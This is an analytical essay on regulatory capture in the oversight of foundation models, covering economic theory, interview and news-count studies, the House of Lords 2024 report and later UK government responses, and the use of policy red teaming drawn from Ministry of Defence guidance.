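# Regulatory capture in the oversight of foundation models, and whether the proposed safeguards reduce it

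## What regulatory capture is and why foundation models are exposed to it

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence on the people who make or enforce the rules leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, oil, drugs and banks. In recent years politicians, researchers and AI companies have begun to apply it to foundation models. These are large AI models, trained on broad data, that many users can adapt to their own purposes, from drafting letters to writing software. The best known are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and EU law calls a similar class "general-purpose AI models". In February 2024 a committee of the UK's House of Lords warned of capture in this field and proposed safeguards against it.

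The term covers two opposite results. In capture through strict rules, established firms obtain requirements that rivals and newcomers cannot afford to meet. A licence so costly that only three companies can get one might be an example. Firms can also obtain rules or enforcement too weak to protect the public, or no rules at all, which is capture through weak rules. This might include an exemption that lets a dangerous model skip its safety tests. People on almost any side of a dispute over AI law can therefore accuse their opponents of seeking capture.

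### From entry barriers to shared assumptions

The modern theory begins with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He started from the state's power to compel people, which no company lawfully has, and listed four favours an industry may seek from that power: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and official price-fixing.

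Stigler thought an industry would usually rather control entry than receive cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. This was how he explained American oil import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. By his figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much, but refiners would have had to split it with every new refinery.

Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also cited Texas and Louisiana, which in the early 1930s let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. When he compared truck weight limits across the American states, he found looser limits where farms had many trucks, where rail hauls were long (so that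 trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

This is decent evidence about trucks, but it falls well short of establishing a general law. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives Stigler's most famous sentence as the main example. Stigler also didn't use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, although later writers have made the two almost inseparable. And one of his own findings doesn't fit well with the idea that the largest firms write the rules for themselves. He found that small firms tend to do better in politics than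 in the market. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago school economist, has defended a less absolute version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. Rules that improve health or safety can still favour big firms. American law makes drug companies prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Neither example is enough to show capture, since a drug law that hurts small firms, for instance, may still be well worth having.

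Later scholars added that industry can also capture regulation by keeping rules weak, and they described less visible ways this can happen. The fullest survey of their work as it applies to AI is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It cites Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review for the point that the many definitions of capture differ but all require industry influence in the policy process. Its account of capture through weak rules draws on Daniel Carpenter's study of drug regulation, a chapter in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which Carpenter edited with Moss.

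Two of the routes to capture require no favours. In information capture, officials depend on the industry for the facts, concepts and options from which they choose. A firm can withhold what it knows or establish early on which questions count as important. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 2009 that a firm can also reduce scrutiny by sending an agency more material than its staff can assess. In cultural capture, officials come to share the industry's assumptions because they have the same background, move in the same circles or look up to the same people. James Kwak developed this idea to explain the behaviour of financial regulators before the crash of 2008. A revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees, can contribute to both kinds of capture because staff bring their assumptions and contacts with them.

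### The two-part test

Wei and colleagues draw on this literature to define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad rules that officials write without industry influence, as well as rules that serve the public but were adopted after heavy lobbying. Some lobbying is desirable because companies have information about their models that officials need.

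Two interviewees independently brought up the case of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs known as a critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Influence of this sort is easy to see, but to call it capture, one would also have to show that the lobbying made the final law worse for the public.

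Capture is hard to prove because it requires showing both that a policy departs from the public interest and that industry influence caused the departure. People disagree about what the public interest in AI is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what regulation should aim at, they collected 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who puts innovation first and someone who puts safety first will judge the same exemption in opposite ways. Causation is also hard to show, because nobody can observe the rule that officials would have written without lobbying. Officials who sincerely doubt that a risk is real may choose a lenient rule on their own, and a lobbyist who wanted the same rule will look successful. Most of the evidence on capture, in AI and elsewhere, is therefore about influence rather than capture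 itself.

### A simplified model of the silent official

Some capture is deliberate. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) model it with a legislature, a regulatory agency and a firm. The agency may learn something about the firm that the legislature does not know, and the firm may gain if the agency keeps quiet. The simplified version below keeps only the agency official's choice and leaves out the design of the firm's contract and prices, which takes up much of the original.

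Let S be what the firm gains if the official suppresses a damaging fact. Let k be the share of that gain that can reach the official. It is small, because outright bribes are illegal and the lawful substitutes, such as the prospect of a well-paid job, are a wasteful way to transfer value. Let R be the reward the official gets for reporting, in pay, promotion or reputation. The official stays silent when

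k × S > R.

Suppose an official at a safety agency finds that a model fails an important test, and the official's silence would save the developer £100 million. If 2% of that can reach the official, silence is worth 0.02 × £100m = £2m to them. If reporting is worth £0.5m to them, the official keeps quiet.

A government could try to fix this by raising R above £2m, which few civil services would consider, or by pushing k below 0.5%, for instance with a long ban on taking jobs in the industry. It could also reduce S by adding a second informant, such as an outside laboratory with its own access to the model, that finds the same fact with probability 0.8. The official's silence then helps the developer only in the remaining 20% of cases, so its expected value to the firm falls to £20m and the official's share falls from £2m to £0.4m. That is less than £0.5m, so the official reports. Any detection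 probability above 75% would be enough.

The result depends on the stakes and on the second informant's independence. If silence is worth £1 billion to the firm, the official's share is still £4m with the second informant in place, and the informant would have to catch more than 97.5% of hidden facts to change the outcome. An outside laboratory that sees only the data the developer chooses to share may miss the very facts the official is hiding, and one that depends on the developer's fees has its own k.

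The published version of the theory, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), contains the related result that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, where inefficiency means a wide gap between what the industry knows and what the legislature knows. In Laffont and Tirole's companion paper with almost the same title, *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988), the regulator may side with the industry, but watchdog groups have a chance to alter the proposed rule at a public hearing. Foundation models fit the description of a wide knowledge gap rather well, since their developers know far more about training data, test results and failures than any legislature does.

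The model cannot account for capture that nobody intends. In the model, the official knows the damaging fact, knows what he or she would gain by staying silent, and decides whether to report it. If k is zero, the official always reports. But an official whose only information comes from the developer may never learn the fact, and so has nothing to report or conceal. An official who has absorbed the view that serious engineers do not worry about such things may see the test result and think it unimportant. Neither a bonus nor a ban on industry jobs would change that behaviour. A second informant would help the official who lacks facts, but would help the official who shares the industry's outlook only if the informant does not share it too.

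### High fixed costs, few firms, large stakes

There are economic reasons to expect more pressure on regulators of foundation models than on regulators of most industries. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one producer can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They point out that training a leading model is very expensive (estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded $100 million), while serving one more customer costs little. The average cost therefore falls as output grows, and a newcomer has to reach a large scale before it can match an established firm's prices. The necessary chips, data and specialist staff are also scarce.

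Vipra and Korinek also argue that the money at stake gives companies reason to lobby even harder than large technology firms already do, which may lead to capture. One model can serve customers in nearly every industry, so its producer may, in the extreme case, be competing for a share of the whole economy. They noted that Google, Microsoft and others had pressed the EU to put obligations on the businesses that use general-purpose models instead of on the developers. Meanwhile, the heads of Google and OpenAI were asking for more regulation, which might burden smaller rivals more. Vipra and Korinek based their argument on incentives and did not measure capture.

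Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) revises the account of the market they gave fourteen months earlier and describes the leading developers as being in "fierce competition". By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking in which users compare answers. The top model beat the runner-up only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, and OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months.

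The industry was still concentrated, though. Nvidia held an estimated 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, and at the end of 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft together received 69% of spending on generative AI. Spending on computing power for the leading models was roughly tripling each year. If revenue doesn't keep up, the market will support fewer firms, and Korinek and Vipra take seriously the possibility that one or two will come to dominate it, as happened with online platforms.

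Those figures are two years old, and a market that changed so much in 14 months has surely changed again, but the list of principal companies still looks short. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as a "handful of companies" and names ten: Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. This is a definition, not a measurement of market share, but few people would draw up a very different list.

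The return of competition probably weakens the case for concern less than it seems to. It does weaken the argument that a single dominant firm will secure regulation that keeps out rivals. Firms with different business models, some selling access to their models and some giving them away, will find it hard to agree on a strict rule that suits them all, but much easier to agree that a rule should be light. Competition also does not reduce the stakes, which drive both the economic argument and the official's calculation described above.

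Strict rules can still do harm because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs the lawyers, documentation and test reports whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a rule that cost every developer £5 million a year would burden small developers more than large ones.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost of the rule | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| £10 billion | £5 million | 0.05% |
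| £500 million | £5 million | 1% |
| £20 million | £5 million | 25% |

The cost will barely affect the largest company but may force the smallest to close. An established firm can therefore sincerely support such a rule on safety grounds and still profit from it. However, the table does not show which firms are deterred from the frontier. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed dismissed the idea of regulatory entry barriers in a market with "billion-dollar training runs", and a £5 million cost is indeed only half a per cent of a £1 billion training run. The burden falls on small developers behind the frontier and on start-ups that adapt existing models.

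An exemption for small firms, or for models trained with less than a set amount of computing power, removes most of that burden, but lobbyists can try to widen it. Another interviewee described industry attempts to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act and to broaden its exemption for open-source models, which anyone can download. Depending on its limits, the same exemption can therefore protect newcomers from capture through strict rules or enable capture through weak ones.

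### Seventeen interviews and a hundred news articles

Direct evidence on AI is thin, and the most careful is still an interview study by Wei and colleagues. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, researchers, and people at American, EU and British think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence, then asked whether any were missing and which mattered most in current AI policy.

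Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. The experts' examples included the claim that regulation would lose the United States a race with China, and the habit of publishing a voluntary safety policy that then becomes the template for law. The former staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners as well as formal lobbying, came up in 13 interviews. Academic capture came up in 10, because university researchers often depend on companies for money and computing power. Information management came up in nine, with examples such as OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The influence of social and intellectual status came up in seven interviews, as did media capture. Only four experts thought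 donations and gifts were an important channel at that point.

Unlike Stigler, most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect market competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. A few saw more mixed motives. The former staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it pays nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up.

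Most of the interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many disliked the amount of influence they saw. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring capture while the debates are still going on. Their sample was small and not random, and showing interviewees a list of channels in advance may have shaped their answers. The counts reflect what informed people outside the companies found worrying in early 2024. The main rules were not yet in force anywhere, so enforcement hardly came up.

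Birhane and colleagues tried to count instances of regulatory capture in news coverage. They listed 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (which includes the revolving door), market influence, elusion of law, and influence over public discourse and knowledge. They then read 100 news articles and marked each mechanism they found. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that experts had put together while studying capture, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits, between October 2023 and March 2025. They found 249 instances in total. Influence over discourse and elusion of law were the most frequent groups, and the most common justification in the articles was the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

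A count like this can prove that journalists reported certain kinds of conduct and show how varied that conduct is. Its results match the interviews on the importance of framing, which carries some weight because the two methods have little in common. But the total of 249 doesn't measure how much capture there is, because the result depends largely on which articles are chosen. Lobbying appears in 40% of the articles the experts had collected and in 3% of the Reuters stories. Thirteen of 17 experts put advocacy among the main channels, and Reuters most likely mentions it so rarely because private meetings seldom make news, whereas lawsuits do. The search also favoured headlines with words such as "antitrust" and the names of big companies, which would tend to bring in stories about alleged lawbreaking.

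Two people independently labelled every article with the mechanisms they found in it. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. More fundamentally, many of the instances would not pass the two-part test. A company that ignores copyright law may be doing wrong, but this is capture only if its influence also explains why the law is weak or why officials fail to enforce it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to quantify the extent of capture or to find its causes. The count does not sufficiently support their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

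Neither study tested a remedy, but Wei and colleagues propose some as directions for further research: more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for academics and auditors, disclosure of lobbying, stricter rules on jobs after public office, earlier access to the drafting of laws for groups outside industry, and procedural checks such as independent review and public advocates. Their interviewees had doubts about several of these. Most thought transparency rules were insufficient, and many thought cultural capture was almost impossible to treat. Limits on moves between industry and government can also keep out the people who understand the technology, and wider consultation takes time while the models keep changing. The House of Lords committee, which reported in the same month as the last interviews, favoured similar remedies, above all expertise and outside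 criticism.

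## The House of Lords report of 2024 and the British government's reply

*Large language models and generative AI* (2024), by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, examines how large language models, the foundation models that work with text, would develop over the following three years and what Britain should do about it. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence. The report covers capture in seven paragraphs and conflicts of interest in eight more, all in a chapter about the commercial fight between companies with closed models and companies with open ones. Companies with closed models keep the workings private and sell access, while those with open models let outsiders download and adapt them. The committee wrote that each side was seeking rules that suited it.

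### Three causes and four warnings

The committee thought lobbying, ignorance or groupthink might lead to capture. Officials who lack technical knowledge may come to rely on a narrow pool of private-sector experts when they write policy and standards, which is information capture. The committee used "groupthink" to mean that one viewpoint becomes dominant and nobody systematically challenges it, and cited Parliament's work on the Chilcot inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war. Groupthink overlaps with cultural capture, but officials can also lead one another into error without industry's influence.

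The committee called the risk of capture "real and growing", citing evidence of industry influence. Witnesses had stressed that the public sector lacked expertise and needed closer links with industry, including exchanges of staff. The press had reported that large technology companies were funding the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic led one industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed another, the AI Alliance. The committee's discussion of capture gave no example of a British rule that industry had already shaped in its favour, so its judgement relied more on informed worry than on cases.

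Many of those who warned of regulatory capture had something to gain. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, said governments must not let large AI businesses use speculative claims about risk to set up a "government-protected cartel". The firm invests in young companies, so it would profit from a market that is easy to enter and lightly regulated. OpenUK, which represents British businesses that work with open technology, also warned of capture and asked for careful distinctions between kinds of openness. Its members would suffer if the law treated every open model as a hazard.

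The Open Markets Institute, a campaign group against monopoly, sells no models, but evidence of capture helps its case for breaking up corporate power. It argued that leading companies might use "far-off, improbable risks" to distract policymakers. Neil Lawrence is the hardest of the four to classify. He holds a Cambridge chair named after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, yet he spoke of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture" and said that big technology companies want closed ecosystems to keep newcomers from disrupting them.

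The companies on the other side had interests too. Google and Microsoft told the committee that they generally supported open technology but that powerful open models were dangerous enough to need more guardrails. Their position might have been a sincere judgement about security, the cartel-building that Andreessen Horowitz had in mind, or both. Getty Images, which was suing the open-model company Stability AI over copyright, warned against exempting open models from obligations. The committee was therefore hearing about capture largely from companies that wanted something from the same regulators, although this does not make any of the witnesses wrong.

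In one case, the committee's recommendation closely followed a witness's wording. Ben Brooks of Stability AI asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The committee recommended making market competition an explicit policy objective, but it dropped the words "open innovation" and added that this did not mean backing open models over closed ones, which suggests it considered who had made the request. Under the two-part test this is influence, and quite possibly useful influence.

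All four warnings concerned capture through strict rules, and the committee's only example of what capture would look like was a barrier to new competitors. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in the same weeks mostly feared capture through weak rules. The committee worried about weak rules in another chapter, where it asked for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models and said it would be naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. But it treated this as a question of safety policy and did not connect it with capture.

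### The safeguards and the routes they cover

The committee's main list, in paragraph 49, applies to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then in charge of AI policy, and to regulators. It was meant to cover internal policy work, dealings with industry and decisions to commission outside advice. The options were:

- metrics to evaluate how new policies and standards affect competition;
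- red teaming, systematic challenge and external critique as a fixed part of making policy;
- more training to improve officials' technical knowledge;
- publication of proposed technical standards and benchmarks for consultation.

The committee also wanted the government to work with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to keep competition in foundation models under close review, and to be more open about senior AI appointments. For these appointments, it wanted the government to describe the types of steps taken to deal with conflicts of interest and to confirm publicly within six months that they were complete. It had in mind Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whom the government had put in charge of its AI taskforce.

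The committee did not say which cause of capture each safeguard is meant to address. The safeguards match the causes described in the academic literature roughly as follows.

| Safeguard | What it could block | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competition metrics | Strict rules that only large firms can afford | Weak rules, which may score well |
| Red teaming and external critique | Groupthink and assumptions borrowed from industry | Pressure on ministers after the review; critics with the same outlook as the officials |
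| Training for officials | Dependence on firms for facts | Shared assumptions; the lure of industry jobs |
| Consultation on draft standards | Hidden barriers and errors that outsiders can spot | Decisions to write no standard at all |
| Market review with the CMA | Rules and conduct that entrench the leading firms | Weak safety rules |
| Openness about conflicts of interest | Private financial motives in senior posts | Interests that nobody declares; information and cultural capture |

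The competition metric is the most one-sided of these. Suppose 40 companies could enter a market under existing rules and a proposed licence would cut that number to five. A count of possible entrants would reveal the problem. But if a lobbyist then persuaded the department to drop the licence along with every safety test, the count would return to 40 and the policy would get the top score. A department that used this metric alone would always have a reason to prefer weak rules, so it would also need a measure of public protection.

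Training officials to evaluate AI models reduces their ignorance, but it may also raise k, the share of a firm's gain that can reach the official, because trained officials are worth more to the companies that build the models. I still expect most departments to benefit overall, since an untrained official may not recognise a damaging fact.

Small firms and public-interest groups can use consultation to point out a costly requirement before it becomes binding, if they have the staff to reply. But the committee's proposal covers only technical standards and benchmarks. An exemption, a decision not to enforce or a bill that ministers quietly shelve would produce no draft to comment on, and much capture through weak rules would take those forms. In support of red teaming, the committee cited the Ministry of Defence's use of the method but offered no evidence of its effect on regulation.

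### Capture that nobody intends

Paragraph 49 is aimed at "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink". It no longer mentions lobbying, which the committee had put first among the causes. None of the safeguards would make officials publish their meetings with companies or wait before taking a job in the industry, although Wei and colleagues suggested both kinds of measure.

The committee may simply have wanted to avoid accusing anyone. It praised people who leave the private sector for public service, often at a financial loss, and wrote that there was no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments and changes in government policy. Its view of how officials go wrong was also reasonable, since many lenient or burdensome rules probably come from officials who never heard the other side.

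The listed measures are therefore best suited to the official whom the economic model leaves out, one who would report a problem but cannot see it. An official who sees the problem and keeps quiet can defeat most of them. A red team reviewing a draft relies largely on facts supplied by the drafters, and training won't change the behaviour of someone who already understands the test result. Some of the measures would still hinder lobbyists. For example, a minister will find it harder to grant a favour after an outside critic has published the objections to it.

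### What ministers offered

Before the report came out, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, how he felt about avoiding capture by the industry. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records his reply on 28 November 2023 that the government would have failed if the winners in AI were simply the companies that had won before. He acknowledged complaints that large companies had dominated the guest list at the Bletchley Park safety summit, and said they were invited because they were closest to producing the most advanced models. He also listed ways to help smaller firms, including skills, computing power and public trust in AI.

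Those measures might produce more competitors, but they would not change how officials reach decisions. Earlier in the session Camrose had explained that the government disbanded its AI Council, a standing group of outside advisers, because the members' terms had ended and he thought quarterly meetings were too slow for the subject. The department now had a pool of experts instead, including some former council members, whom it could consult as needed. This is quicker, but it depends more on officials knowing what to ask and whom, because a standing council can raise matters they haven't thought of.

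One of his officials, Sam Cannicott, gave an answer more relevant to information capture. He said that only industry could then evaluate advanced models, and that the new AI Safety Institute would give the government an independent view. In the economic model's terms, the institute would be a second informant.

Michelle Donelan (2024), the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the formal response on 17 April 2024. She used three paragraphs to address the committee's seven conclusions and recommendations on competition, capture and conflicts of interest. A bill then before Parliament would give the CMA stronger powers over digital markets, and the government would continue to work closely with it. Officials were talking to open-source developers so that any future rules would do them as little harm as possible. Everyone who joined the AI Safety Institute's research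 unit had to declare conflicts of interest, which the department handled through a process agreed by its most senior civil servant, the permanent secretary.

Her answer to these recommendations left out red teaming, external critique, competition metrics and consultation on draft standards. The rule on declarations was also narrower than the committee had asked for, since it applied only to one unit of one institute, while the committee had been concerned with the whole department and its regulators.

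Stowell (2024) replied on 2 May that she was disappointed. Her letter, like paragraph 49, was about "unintended risks". She argued that protection against capture needed to "go beyond declaring interests". She again asked for competition to become an explicit objective, and this time specified that officials should build it into the design and review of new policies and standards and subject it to structured criticism from inside and outside government. She also warned that even an unfounded perception of closeness between policymakers and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust.

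In her second letter, on 16 May, Donelan (2024) said that promoting competition was already a core objective of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation, and that before legislating the government would consider whether new measures would unduly dampen competition. This partly meets the committee's request, though a promise to consider something is much looser than a metric. She named OpenUK, Mozilla and GitHub as the open-source groups her officials were consulting. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which was also the principal backer of OpenAI, so open and closed interests were less clearly divided than the letters imply.

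Donelan was more confident about the reliance on outsiders. She wrote that the government had brought technical expertise in-house "without compromising our impartiality" and had built a team at the AI Safety Institute "with experience from leading AI companies". This answers half of the committee's diagnosis, because an official who once trained models at a laboratory can tell when a company's claims make no sense, and that reduces information capture. But people bring their assumptions with them when they change employers, and some will want to go back. Donelan offered the companies' former staff as the remedy for dependence on those companies, but she did not say how the department would check for a shared outlook, which is what the committee had meant by systematic challenge.

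She added that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not determine regulation. That limits the damage a captured institute could do directly. But she also expected it to provide "foundational insights" for how Britain governs AI, so information capture remains possible. Six days after this letter, Rishi Sunak called a general election, which his party lost.

### The debate of November 2024

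The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, under a Labour government. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records three committee members discussing capture. Baroness Wheatcroft said that avoiding it was one of the report's two most important messages. Lord Kamall warned that big companies might lobby for regulations that benefited them and disadvantaged others. Stowell said that officials would always be catching up with the technology and would have to bring in expertise from business. She also objected to the new Secretary of State's suggestion that governments should treat technology companies like nation states.

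Several peers wanted industry to have more of a say. Lord Ranger said every AI business he had met wanted the opportunity to contribute to new regulation. Stowell cited American technology firms and investors in support of Britain's approach, which leaves AI to the existing regulator in each sector. This is consistent with her warning, because the committee had always wanted closer links with industry as long as stronger safeguards came with them. But it shows how readily even people watching for capture use the industry's opinion in their arguments. Lord Knight also complained that most parliamentarians leave technology to "a small group of usual suspects".

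Lord Vallance, the science minister, answered for the government and did not mention regulatory capture. He promised binding requirements for the "handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, a legal basis for the AI Safety Institute and an extensive consultation on an AI bill. He said the CMA's new powers would begin by January 2025. Asked about mandatory safety tests, he defended the existing voluntary arrangement, under which the large companies worked with the institute.

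His plan would still have affected the risk of capture. Like an exemption for small firms, a rule that binds only a handful of very large companies spares start-ups but gives lobbyists a threshold to contest. Consultation with academics and peers might counter that lobbying, but only if ministers published a bill.

### What the government has adopted since

The clearest success is openness about conflicts of interest. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published its registers of interest on 14 October 2024, and *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) followed four days later. It lists the directorships he declared and has a section on the measures agreed to manage possible conflicts. The department used the same format for Lord Willetts, who chairs its Regulatory Innovation Office. In the debate, Stowell welcomed the change. Hogarth's entry appeared 16 months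 after the announcement of his appointment, but the committee had wanted confirmation within six months.

A register of interests depends on what people declare. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) records that Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan in 2024 and later became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that while writing the plan he sat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a fund that invests in AI companies, and that the department's register had never listed the role. The department said he had left the fund. The fund later said he had stepped down that same week, after Democracy for Sale began asking questions.

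The role was already public, because ARIA, the public research funding agency that Clifford chaired, had listed it in October 2024 in its *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2024). When asked about a different investment, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had said that Clifford declared all relevant conflicts to the permanent secretary. Two public bodies could thus publish different accounts of one man's interests, and a reader of only one register would have missed something relevant. Nothing here shows that the fund affected the plan.

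The committee's other proposals have fared worse. Parliament strengthened the CMA's powers in May 2024, which at least partly met the committee's wishes on competition. Ministers relied mainly on hiring for technical knowledge. In their answers on capture, they did not promise red teaming, external critique or a competition metric. Departments may run such exercises without announcing them, but the public cannot then know whether the critics were independent or whether anyone listened to them.

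The committee addressed its advice to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which no longer exists. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, distributed its work among other departments. According to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The Prime Minister's office gained an AI taskforce and an adviser on AI. Power over AI policy now sits closer to the Prime Minister, and any habits of internal challenge that DSIT had developed may not carry over.

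Parliament has meanwhile turned its attention to the absence of rules. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that the large companies that develop AI systems have far too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use them. Vipra and Korinek noted that Google and Microsoft had pressed for much the same division of duties in the EU. A single regulator could close that gap, but it would also give companies a single body to influence, making the unused safeguards more important.

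In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) confirmed that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced models, two years after Vallance promised binding requirements. The committee identified ten gaps, including no legal power to obtain access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reports and inadequate protection for whistleblowers. Information capture could happen through gaps like these. The AI Security Institute can test a new model before release only if the developer agrees.

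To call the missing statute capture through weak rules, one would have to show that companies talked ministers out of it, and there are other explanations. Britain changed its Prime Minister twice in this period. Donelan had said in April 2024 that the government would not rush to legislate before it understood the evidence. Stowell, who pressed the case on capture harder than anyone, closed the 2024 debate by also warning ministers not to rush to regulation.

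On 30 November 2026 Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and would soon speak to the head of OpenAI. He also promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion, which resembles the consultation the Lords had recommended.

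*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes an exchange in which Burnham, the Prime Minister, told a committee of MPs that his intervention had come out of conversations with the laboratories, the AI Security Institute and other leaders. Some in the industry had told him that intervention was needed, which a critic from the Andreessen Horowitz school might interpret as the leading companies asking for rules that suit them. But the institute had also written to him to warn that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, so he was not depending on the companies alone, whereas his predecessors largely had to before 2023.

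One of his four principles is that independent experts should check whether developers are managing the risks, and he suggested that these experts might work inside the laboratories. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. An expert inside a laboratory may see far more than one who reads its publications, but the insider's independence will depend on who decides what they can tell the public.

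## Red teaming of policy: military reviews, experiments and independent scrutiny of draft rules

In policy red teaming, assigned critics look for flaws in a draft policy before anyone adopts it. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended this to guard against capture, and a footnote defines red teaming as a structured way of challenging ideas from an adversary's perspective. Model red teaming is a different activity, in which testers attack an AI system to find dangerous or faulty behaviour, for instance by trying to get it to explain how to make a nerve agent.

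Testing a model does not by itself protect a rule from capture. If testers show that a model can help a novice make a poison, officials may still exempt it because the developer has persuaded them that strict rules would drive jobs abroad, or the rule they drafted may never have required the test for a model of that size. Companies can influence decisions about which models need testing, what counts as a failure and what happens after one. A good test gives critics of the policy better facts, but they still have to examine the policy.

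### Six people and an exam question

The Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) explains how a formal red team should work. A sponsor commissions the review, sets its question and scope, and should be prepared to act on the answer. The ministry prefers a team formed for one plan to a standing team. It recommends four to eight members and considers six ideal, because smaller teams lack variety and people contribute less in larger ones. The team should include both experts in the subject and good analytical thinkers who know nothing about it.

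The team's leader must make sure the team gets the information it needs. In one of the handbook's methods, the team lists every source behind a plan and checks whether the planners quoted it fairly, whether it shows signs of bias, and whether the sources are too few or too alike. In another, the team writes down all the plan's assumptions, including unstated ones, and asks what evidence supports each and what would follow if it were false. The team then rates each assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported.

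Both methods suit AI rules fairly well. A draft might, for example, exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computing power. The check on sources might show that nine of the 12 documents behind the threshold came from developers or from researchers they fund. Such dependence leads to information capture, and the drafters could easily have missed it because each document might look respectable on its own. The review of assumptions would identify the belief that a model trained with less computing power is less dangerous, and the critics could ask how long that will remain true.

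The handbook distinguishes a red team from a red cell, whose members play an adversary or another interested party. A red cell could play a developer trying to stay just below the threshold, or a large company looking for ways to use the rule against a small one. Neither exercise requires accusing a real company of anything.

The red team reports to the sponsor in writing, in a briefing or both, and the planners usually see the findings too. The Ministry of Defence's *The Good Operation* (2018), a guide for officials who plan military operations, warns critics not to wait until it is too late to change course. It also tells officials who reject a challenge to explain their reasoning, with evidence where necessary. They have to give this explanation only to a colleague, who is then expected to accept the decision except in cases of impropriety. The guide does not require anyone to publish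 the exchange.

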